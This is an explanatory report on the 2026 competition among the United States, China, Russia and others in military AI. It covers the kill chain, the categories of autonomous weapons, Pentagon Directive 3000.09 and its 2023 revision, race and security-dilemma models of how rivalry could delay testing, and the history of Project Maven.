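# Military AI and automated defence: the competition between the United States, China, Russia and other powers in 2026

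## What military AI is and how to tell whether states are racing

Military AI is software that learns from data or reasons over it, and that armed forces use for any purpose from logistics to weapons. In December 2026 the United States, China and Russia are competing to build and field it, along with a growing number of other states. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027, according to a memorandum disclosed in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Chinese army's own media report that fighter pilots are practising in simulators with "loyal wingmen", combat drones that fly alongside a crewed jet, according to *AI-Powered Loyal Wingmen Join Chinese Fighter Pilot Training* (Indian Defense News, 2026). Russia and Ukraine are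 in the fifth year of a war in which drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). In Geneva on 21 November, after more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons, governments agreed to continue the talks until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, published by WFTV).

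Nobody can tell whether this rivalry slows down the rules, tests and reviews meant to keep military AI systems reliable and lawful unless they know what those systems do and when in an attack they do it.

### One strike, from detection to damage assessment

US officers call the steps of an attack the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) introduces the idea with a strike on 7 April 2003, two weeks into the US invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to attack, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater. The phrase goes back to a 1996 speech by the Air Force's chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, who named only the steps up to "target". "Engage" and "assess" came later, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess*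 (2000) recounts.

Finding means noticing a possible target, here a man at an address. Fixing means establishing what and where it is, and tracking means following it if it moves. Targeting includes choosing the weapon and aim point, estimating harm to civilians, checking the rules of engagement and getting approval. Engaging is the attack itself, and assessing means finding out what the attack did. The last step mattered in Baghdad because Hussein survived, and US soldiers captured him eight months later.

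The Baghdad strike was dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during the day's operations. In deliberate targeting, planners usually start 72 to 96 hours ahead and write each strike into a daily order. Both follow the same steps on different timescales, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. The authority to approve strikes can also differ. Once a commander has approved a planned mission, the crew normally has authority to engage, but for unplanned targets the commander of the whole force decides who may approve what.

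AI can be used at every step. It can do some of the sensing. In 2017 the US military had more drone footage, satellite images and intercepted signals than anyone could make sense of, so Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan helped to set up Project Maven, which applied software to the pictures, according to *Mutually automated destruction*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express. AI can also sort information, as Ukraine's Delta does. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes how volunteers began Delta in 2016 as a digital map, and how it now merges feeds from drones, satellites, acoustic detectors and civilians' reports. Other software makes recommendations, ranking possible targets or matching them with weapons. With terminal guidance, software on board a drone can steer it through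 the last stretch to its target after jamming has cut the radio link. Software can also decide what to attack, picking the target and attacking it with no further human action.

Assessment gets less attention than any of these, though it takes a great deal of labour. According to the general in charge of the 2011 air campaign over Libya, whose account is reprinted in U.S. Air Force doctrine, a single Air Force centre produced about three-quarters of the targets and virtually all the damage assessments. The doctrine also warns that assessment can lag behind operations. A force that speeds up finding and striking targets, but not assessment, will know less about what it has just hit.

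### Four kinds of system

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Most of the debate uses terms from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive classifies these systems by the role of the human operator and hardly at all by how sophisticated the machine is.

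A decision-support system proposes targets, plans or priorities to people, who formally make the decision. The best-known American one is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn insist that such systems "are not weapon systems", because humans decide whether to proceed and then pass the target to whoever operates the weapon. Bondar and Mande of CSIS want the Pentagon to widen its definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software that can select targets and direct force without an operator. Maven falls outside both definitions as long as a person approves each target. The disagreement is over systems that act without that approval, and it matters in practice because Directive 3000.09 exempts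 systems that are not weapons. A recommendation engine that shapes a whole air campaign can therefore avoid the review that a single model of armed drone has to pass.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that a human has selected. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles and then dives on its target), were semi-autonomous. The operator flew the drone and chose the target, and the guidance system could pursue that target if the link dropped. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives this example and also identifies an ambiguity in the definition. If a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The Pentagon has not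 specified how narrowly a "target group" must be defined, and a broad definition would leave more of the target selection to the weapon.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Since the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters, and Just Security counts it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's test. Radars are easy to find because they emit signals. It is much less certain that anyone has fielded a weapon that does the same with vehicles or people. Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U drone, which appeared in February 2025, as autonomous. Bondar and Mande write at one point that no one has yet fielded full autonomy on board a drone, with Russia closest, and at another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Campaigners cited by WFTV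 speak of select instances but no widespread rollout, and the public evidence probably doesn't support a stronger claim.

Automated defence detects and counters missiles, drones or cyberattacks faster than a person could decide each step. The US Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that protects ships, have done this since the 1980s. "Defence" describes a purpose, so the category overlaps with the others. For example, a gun that opens fire by itself while a sailor supervises is also an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. Directive 3000.09 does not cover automated cyber defence.

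The same machine can also move between categories without any visible change. Anduril, a Californian defence start-up, markets its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission under supervision, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on every attack. Just Security concludes that whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on how the army chooses to use it.

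### In the loop, on the loop, and out of touch

A system has a human in the loop if a person must start each engagement, and a human on the loop if the machine starts engagements and a person can stop them. Neither term specifies what that person knows or how many seconds they have to decide.

Human supervision of a weapon can fail because there is too little time. A sailor can switch off a gun that reacts faster than any human, but can hardly judge each object it fires at. Supervision can also fail because the operator loses contact with the weapon. Bondar and Mande treat the radio link as the shared weakness of today's drones, because jamming, hills or distance can break it. Autonomy solves this by letting a drone continue its attack without the link, but nobody can then call it off.

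The harder problem with decision-support systems is how much their users know. A person who approves a list of targets sees only those the software selected. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) suggests that the Chinese army wants such systems partly because it distrusts its own officers' decisions. An officer would find it hard to overrule software that superiors bought for that reason. The paper warns that overreliance could raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation. This is a forecast based on procurement documents, not on observation of how Chinese officers behave.

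Heather Roff, a scholar of autonomous weapons quoted by the Future of Life Institute, argues that the phrase "in the loop" may hinder clear thinking about what is wrong with these weapons. Every attack has a human behind it somewhere, so the presence of one does little to show whether a weapon is acceptable. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not manual control. The Congressional Research Service reads this as broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. On that reading, a commander may have exercised judgment hours before the weapon fires, with nobody watching when it does.

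Militaries are under strong pressure to use fewer people. In Ukraine, hitting one target with a single first-person-view drone (one that its pilot flies through an on-board camera) can take three to six people, by CSIS's count. Most of them are flying, watching sensor feeds or preparing the payload, and software could replace them with little loss of human control. Replacing the commander who decides whether to attack would remove much more of that control.

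### What counts as a safeguard

A safeguard is any rule, test, review, staffing requirement, contract term or treaty meant to keep military AI reliable, lawful and under human control. The earliest safeguards apply while programmers are writing the code. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Pentagon developers have had to treat AI-generated code as unverified since 8 September 2026, and a human must approve any change AI makes to functions that affect safety or security.

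Directive 3000.09 requires testing to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it stays within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the engagement or ask the operator. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, it must be tested again, which is expensive for drones whose software changes often. Senior officials must approve a covered system before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress now requires notice of any such waiver.

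The safeguards in the field are training, doctrine, rules of engagement and estimates of civilian harm. A supplier may add its own safeguards by contract, and the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a dispute over these in 2026. States also make political declarations, such as the American one of 2023 on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by late 2024. A treaty would carry more weight than these declarations. States are negotiating one under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any one government can block a text because decisions need consensus.

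Some of these safeguards fail more visibly than others. Journalists can report when treaty talks stall, but a testing programme can lose staff or time while the written rule stays fully in force, and outsiders may not learn of it for years, if ever. Anyone looking for the effects of rivalry therefore has to check waivers, test schedules and staff numbers as well as published rules.

What a test measures also matters. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the creation of the Autonomous Warfare Command, promised in an October 2026 letter that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which ones grow. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* adds that the letter gave no date for operational testing. Combat performance is a demanding test of whether a weapon beats the enemy, but a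 poor test of whether it spares people it should not attack, unless somebody records that too.

### Who is ahead, and how anyone would know

Claims about military AI may concern a plan, a purchase, a fielded system or use in combat, and reports often confuse these stages even though they are far apart. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) uses drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks between the Pentagon's call for rapid AI adoption and actual adoption.

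Budget figures are the easiest evidence to quote but the least informative about AI. The Indian Express describes a Pentagon budget request that included more than $13 billion for autonomous systems. According to CSIS, the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for fiscal year 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group alone. Both figures are requests, they cover different things, and neither is a total for military AI. Chinese figures are even less informative. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, from December 2026, cites a consultancy's estimate that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the United States. It also cites the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's totals for 2025, which put American military spending at $954 billion and China's at $336 billion. Both comparisons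 can be right because equipment is only part of military spending. The article's only estimate for Chinese military AI, more than $1.6 billion a year, dates from 2020.

Tenders are better evidence of intentions. Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese army published in 2023 and 2024, many of them for small sums and with deadlines of three to six months. They found a persistent interest in countering American strengths, above all at sea and in space. The documents leave out classified work, include no major weapons, and do not show whether any request led to something that worked. CSET, the Georgetown University centre behind the tender study, also collected 2,857 contract award notices from the same two years, with 1,560 organisations among the winners. Awards are somewhat stronger evidence because they prove that the army chose a supplier, but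 they do not show that the supplier delivered the product or that a unit used it.

Parades and demonstrations show that a system exists and, at best, that it can fly. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reported a warning in September 2026 from a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company. The institute cautioned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. The warning is useful because the company has good reason to view such displays favourably. Factories show how many airframes a country could build, but neither factories nor parades reveal much about software, which is the main thing to assess in military AI.

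Even when a weapon has been used in combat, it is often unclear whether it acted autonomously. Investigators can identify a drone's camera and processor from its wreckage, but they can seldom tell which mode it was in when it struck. A 2021 UN report said that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had gone after convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted as fully autonomous weapons. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this, according to Just Security.

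Leaks, by contrast, give precise details of a state's intentions but not of its results. The memorandum that Vincent obtained gives 7 January 2027 as the deadline for nominating the new command's first chief, but doesn't describe what the command's drones can do. Anonymous officials know more, but their interest in protecting their budgets can bias what they say.

Even people with access to secrets are unsure which country leads. New York Times reporters, writing in The Indian Express, interviewed American defence and intelligence officials and judged it "unclear" which nation is furthest ahead. Intelligence officials told them that Chinese, American and Russian operatives, roughly like outsiders, study one another's factory lines, displays and arms deals to work out what the others are doing.

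States are racing if each acts because of what the others do, whichever of them leads, so the evidence to look for is reaction. After a September 2025 parade in Beijing at which Chinese forces showed drones built to fly beside fighter jets, Pentagon officials concluded that their own programme lagged and pressed American companies to hurry. Anduril began producing a similar aircraft in Ohio the following March, three months early, and a defence official called this part of an effort to close the gap. Production was already scheduled, so the parade may explain the early start better than the decision to build the factory. Shanahan, by contrast, traces Project Maven to a glut of data, an explanation that does not depend on a rival.

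Horowitz objects to the term "AI arms race". He told the same reporters that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that nobody speaks of an electricity arms race. His objection seems right for logistics software and for much of armies' use of AI to process images and paperwork. It is less persuasive for the drone wingmen, because American officials said they were hurrying in response to the Chinese aircraft.

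## How rivalry could delay safeguards

Rivalry delays a safeguard when somebody postpones a test, waives a review or refuses a rule because of what a rival might do in the meantime. Hurrying alone does not weaken safeguards, since a company can start building combat drones three months early and still test every one of them. Scholars of international relations have long explained why sensible governments might delay safeguards in this way even when neither side wants a war.

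### The security dilemma

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. The others arm in turn, and the first state may end up poorer and no safer than before. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the security dilemma describes military AI better than the phrase "arms race" does.

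Making a rival less safe can be justified because it may deter an attack, but the rival's reaction can leave both sides worse off. Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides then suffered from it, and neither army gained much.

Scharre sees two ways AI could repeat this. The first is by speeding up fighting. In 2016 Robert Work, then the Pentagon's deputy secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors let machines make decisions faster than people could, "even if they're bad". Stock exchanges have a similar problem with high-speed trading, but regulators make them halt when prices move too quickly, and nobody has the authority to halt two armies.

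Rivalry could also delay safeguards if each side cuts tests to get its systems to the troops before the other does. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that states that feel threatened by others' military investment may be less willing to test rigorously, especially if they expect AI to be decisive. It is also hard to check whether the fear is justified. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way analysts count planes or missiles, so two governments can reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

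### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. They had in mind a race to build the first very powerful AI, but they say the model can also apply to other technology races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. It then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Going from total safety to no precautions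 adds only 1 to a team's score, so when *μ* is large, capability affects who wins more than safety does.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win. But the team wins one time in *n*, and when it does, it is now *ε* more likely to cause a disaster. The two effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. At this point no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

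With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. In the two-team case, halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero.

Better information usually makes things worse. For *μ* = 2 and full enmity, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
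| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. A leader that knows a challenger is close drops precautions to stay in front, while one that is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead.

Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra rivals can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take big risks and they seldom win against many rivals. At *μ* = 5 and half enmity, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. When enmity and *μ* are both low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

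Secrecy may not make real armies careful. The teams in the model know the true range of possible capabilities, while a real government may assume the worst about a rival it cannot see. The result also concerns only information about strength, so it does not count against Scharre's proposal that states tell each other how they test their systems.

The model simplifies military competition in other ways. It has one winner and one disaster, but armies field many systems over many years, and most failures are local. It also assumes that precautions only slow a team down, so how well it applies to weapons depends largely on whether that is true of them.

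### Who pays when a system fails

An invented game with two states makes the incentives easier to see. Each state either tests its new system fully or fields it early. A state that fields early while the other is still testing gains 4, and the other loses 4. If both field early, neither gets ahead. Fielding early also carries an expected accident cost of 2, which falls on the state that does it. State A's result comes first in each cell:

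| | B tests fully | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| **A fields early** | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

A does better by fielding early whether B tests (2 rather than 0) or fields early (−2 rather than −4). The same is true for B, so both field early and each gets −2, although each would get 0 if both tested.

Suppose the loss from an accident rises to 5 while everything else, including the intensity of the rivalry, stays the same. The payoff from fielding early then falls from 0 to −1 against a rival that tests, and from −4 to −5 against a rival that also fields early. Testing becomes the better choice whatever the other side does.

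Whether a government fields a system early depends partly on whom a failure would harm. Suppose a failure would do 5 units of harm, but 3 of them would fall on foreign civilians whom the government ignores. The government counts only 2 and fields the system early. It does the same if it underestimates the danger. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes "hype periods" in which people believe a technology works better than it does and stop looking for its errors.

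The advantage of being first also affects whether states test. If a state gains only 1 from being first and loses only 1 from being second, an accident loss of 2 is enough to make both states test. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, expected armies to copy one another quickly if military AI grew out of commercial software, and early adopters to keep a longer lead if it came from military laboratories.

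With the original numbers, both states would gain from an agreement to test, but each would also gain by breaking it, so they would need a way to check compliance. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors could tell the banned SS-20 missile from the outwardly identical SS-25 by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) says that nobody has a comparable method for AI. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) argues that proposed limits on AI are unwise because reliable verification is nearly impossible. This is a serious objection to treaties that ask states to act against their own interests. It matters less where a state's own losses from failure are high, because that state would test without a treaty.

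### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Scharre concludes that military AI does not meet the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which requires abnormal growth in military spending by two or more states at once, caused by competition between them. Under that definition, normal growth was 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and can reach 25%. Bloomberg Government estimated that the United States spent $5 billion on AI research and development for defence in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition" between the United States and China.

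The figures are not quite conclusive, because a share of the budget doesn't show how fast spending is growing. An item that starts at 0.7% of the budget could double three years in a row without pushing growth in the total past 10%. The 2020 estimate is also old. The Pentagon's 2027 request for its autonomous warfare group alone is more than ten times as large, though the two figures cover different things.

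Horowitz's comparison of AI to electricity is a reason to doubt that countries are in one race with one finishing line, but they could still be in several narrower ones. Horowitz seems to accept this, since he wrote in CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) that there would be "many AI arms races" rather than a single, exclusively military one.

Neither objection removes the danger to safeguards. Scharre thinks believing in a race can lead armies to cut tests, whether or not the race exists, and advises governments to stop claiming that there is one.

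### Why competition might reward testing

Horowitz also disputes the assumption that precautions only slow a state down, and his reasoning implies that a dangerous enemy is a reason to test more. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview, Horowitz told Jordan Schneider that unreliable weapons work badly by definition and that commanders whose lives depend on their weapons are "strongly incentivized to get it right".

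The Cold War offers some evidence that safeguards can develop during a rivalry. American nuclear researchers devised the first risk-analysis frameworks at its height, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Scharre notes that the US Navy's submarine force has kept accidents extremely rare through strict procedures, while the Soviet and later Russian force has had a much higher accident rate. Both fleets were part of the same rivalry, so rivalry alone cannot explain how careful each was.

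Still, militaries tolerate many accidents. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020. Militaries can also sacrifice reliability to meet a deadline. Developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. But the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so skipped tests alone don't show that an arms race was the cause.

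A slow programme is not necessarily careful. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

Horowitz makes an exception for senior leaders, who may trust the recommendations of AI tools too much and who lack the incentives and training that discipline troops in the field. The argument from reliability is therefore stronger for a drone that might crash on its own operators than for software that ranks targets for a distant headquarters. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider wartime pressure for hasty deployment plausible but "highly conditional". It depends on how much precautions reduce speed and capability, and on how strongly fighters prefer predictable systems.

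### Race talk as an argument against rules

People can also cite a rival as a reason to drop safeguards at home, even if the rival has done nothing. The law professor Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up oversight of AI to win. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a 2025 hearing, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security.

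Abiri argues that sacrificing regulation for a lead in AI makes sense only if the lead lasts, rules slow developers down substantially, and the security gained by leading outweighs the new vulnerabilities. Abiri's best figures concern whether a lead lasts. On one popular ranking of chatbots, the top American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. That is good evidence against a permanent lead in chatbots, but a few months' advantage could matter to an army at war.

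It is less clear whether talk of a race blocks rules. The US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, with supporters warning of defeat by China, but the ban did not become law. China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft of its 2023 rules on generative AI but kept security assessments. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* observes that people can declare an arms race to demand more spending, to criticise incumbents or to appeal for measures that reduce risk. In 2015 AI researchers warned of an arms race to try to stop autonomous weapons. The US National Security Commission on AI expected Russia and China to test less rigorously, but recommended that the Pentagon improve its own testing.

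Abiri shows convincingly that companies and politicians use China as an argument against regulation. The argument's effect on the outcome is harder to show, because companies have commercial reasons to resist rules anyway. Most of Abiri's examples come from civilian law, where a legislature has to agree. The argument may work better inside a defence ministry, which can change many of its own policies without a vote. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, praised a formula for changing policy: "question every requirement, delete the dumb ones, and accelerate like hell."

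### What would count as evidence

If the security dilemma is eroding safeguards, we would expect officials to waive a test or shorten a review soon after a rival shows or fields a new capability, and to do so for the system meant to counter it. Internal memos that name the rival would be better evidence than speeches. Cuts to safeguards that came before the rival's move, or that affected offices unconnected with it, would suggest another cause. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, a state with a challenger close behind would also take more risks than one with a comfortable lead.

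If Horowitz is right about commanders, armies under the greatest pressure should send back weapons that fail and spend more on testing as they buy more. Repeated use of systems with known faults would be evidence against his view. His view would also be wrong in part if an army quickly fixed the faults that endangered its own troops but left those that endangered civilians.

Scharre's conclusion about the term "arms race" would need revision if the United States and China were each increasing military spending by more than 10% a year after inflation in response to the other. Safeguards could weaken even without such growth.

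Abiri's account would gain support if officials cited China to remove rules that had barely slowed anything down, or kept citing it after Beijing had tightened its own rules. It would lose support if strong rules passed despite talk of rivalry, or if officials used the rivalry to win money for testing. Some decisions will fit more than one explanation, since an official may sincerely fear China and also have disliked the rule for years. Records of the official's views on the rule from before China acted would help to separate these motives.

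## From the first autonomy rules to the war in Ukraine, 2012 to 2024

The United States issued its first rules on weapon autonomy on 21 November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed Directive 3000.09. It was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The group thought such weapons did not yet exist, although Israel's Harpy drones had been able to hunt radars by themselves for about two decades.

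### What the directive requires

Many people thought the policy was stricter than it was. ICRAC's *US killer robot policy*, an article from a group that campaigns for robot arms control, says people wrongly believed that a human would always decide when a robot kills and that the Pentagon had declared a ten-year moratorium. The belief in a moratorium may come from a clause under which the policy document would expire in November 2022 unless renewed.

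The directive sets out who must approve autonomous weapons and what they must check first. It does not ban these weapons or require a human in the loop, so a weapon that passes may select and attack targets on its own, including people. The Congressional Research Service was still correcting news reports on this point in March 2026.

The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is loose. A US government paper of 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. For a gun that shoots down missiles, the standard might require little more than an officer's decision to switch it on. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. That is a fair criticism of the phrase, and it means the directive has to rely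 mainly on its testing and review rules.

The Pentagon revised those rules in January 2023. The main changes are easiest to see by comparing the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023):

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of testing | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | Give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
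| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Supervised defences that skip senior review | Those protecting crewed bases and craft | Also those sited elsewhere on a network, or guarding uncrewed craft |
| Changes to an approved weapon | New tests | New tests, and a new senior review if the changes are substantial |
| Who can request a waiver | Three senior officials together | Any one of four |

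Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a clause-by-clause commentary, Scharre (2023) calls the new testing language "a softer requirement" but welcomes the limit on area because it rules out weapons that roam without bounds. The revision also applies the testing rules to weapons regardless of how the Pentagon buys them, and it narrows the loophole around "target groups". A human can select a particular formation of tanks as a target group, but not a model of tank.

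### The senior review, step by step

The office developing a weapon must first decide whether the weapon needs a senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt. Supervised defences that fire only at objects such as incoming missiles are also exempt, as are systems that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment. Under the 2012 text, it was unclear where to ask whether a weapon needed review, and the buying process did not require anyone to raise the question. Since 2023 the office has had to record why it claims an exemption, and a working group of officials can advise it.

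If no exemption applies, the request goes to the under secretary for policy. That official must approve the weapon before formal development, and so must the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All three check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the commander's limits and accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. They also need to see a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

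The second review comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The officials can no longer rely on plans. They must verify that testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, that trained operators can understand its controls, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. They also need a completed legal review and a system for spotting changes that could cause failures later.

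In 2012 the deputy secretary's waiver for urgent military need could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception. A service that gets a waiver must still test its weapon and have lawyers review it, because the waiver doesn't cover the chapter on testing and a separate clause still requires legal reviews, but the three senior officials no longer have to confirm that it has done so.

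The 2012 version also required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft to be designed so that they would not choose new targets if they lost their radio link. The 2023 text omits this requirement, but a drone built to pick its own targets after jamming would still count as an autonomous weapon and need the full review.

Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how well the review works. In 2019, more than six years after Carter signed the directive, a spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through it. In January 2023, an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons. That November, a spokeswoman would not say whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under review, Bajak (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*. Either few weapons qualified for review or some that should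 have been reviewed were not.

It is hard to attribute the softer wording of 2023 to rivalry, because some of the other changes made the rules stricter, and Scharre thinks many of them were meant to make the rules clearer. Rivalry affects the earlier decision to build autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop them if its competitors do.

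### Early Chinese and Russian programmes

Russia's military planners set a goal in 2014 of making 30% of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Russia met this goal, because they do not know how the planners would have measured "combat power". According to The Indian Express, an armed uncrewed vehicle that the Russian army tested in Syria in 2018 lost its signal and missed targets. Russia did better in the air with the Lancet, a loitering munition that people at first piloted throughout its flight and that later gained autonomous targeting features.

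In 2016, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison at the Zhuhai air show. A separate film showed drones destroying a missile launcher, but it was an animation. The company had shown that it could keep 67 drones in formation, which is useful for a swarm, but not that they could find or hit a target.

The results of this work are easier to see in Chinese industry than in combat. Under a strategy called civil-military fusion, the government pushed commercial technology companies into military procurement and joint research, and the army became a growing customer for makers of drones and uncrewed boats. CSET's contract notices list many winners, which is consistent with the policy having widened the supplier base, though they do not show how many were newcomers. China also had an advantage in the civilian market, where DJI dominated worldwide sales of small drones and many of their parts.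 This left American forces trying to avoid a Chinese supply chain for equipment they needed.

The United States was the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomy in weapons. Outsiders can study how it loosened or tightened particular clauses, but they have much less information about Russian and Chinese policy, which makes comparison uneven.

### Project Maven and the Google protest

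Project Maven was the best-known American programme of the period. Robert Work, Carter's successor as deputy secretary, created it on 26 April 2017 in a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work wrote that the Pentagon had to use AI better to keep its advantages over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Yet the first task was to sort drone footage for the campaign against the Islamic State, which was not a rival in AI. Shanahan's explanation, that the military had more data than it could watch, fits that task better. Work's concern about competitors does fit the urgency of the schedule, which required the team to add software to existing programmes in 90-day sprints and report to him every month. The memorandum gave the Pentagon's lawyers a seat on the steering group but set no standard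 for accuracy.

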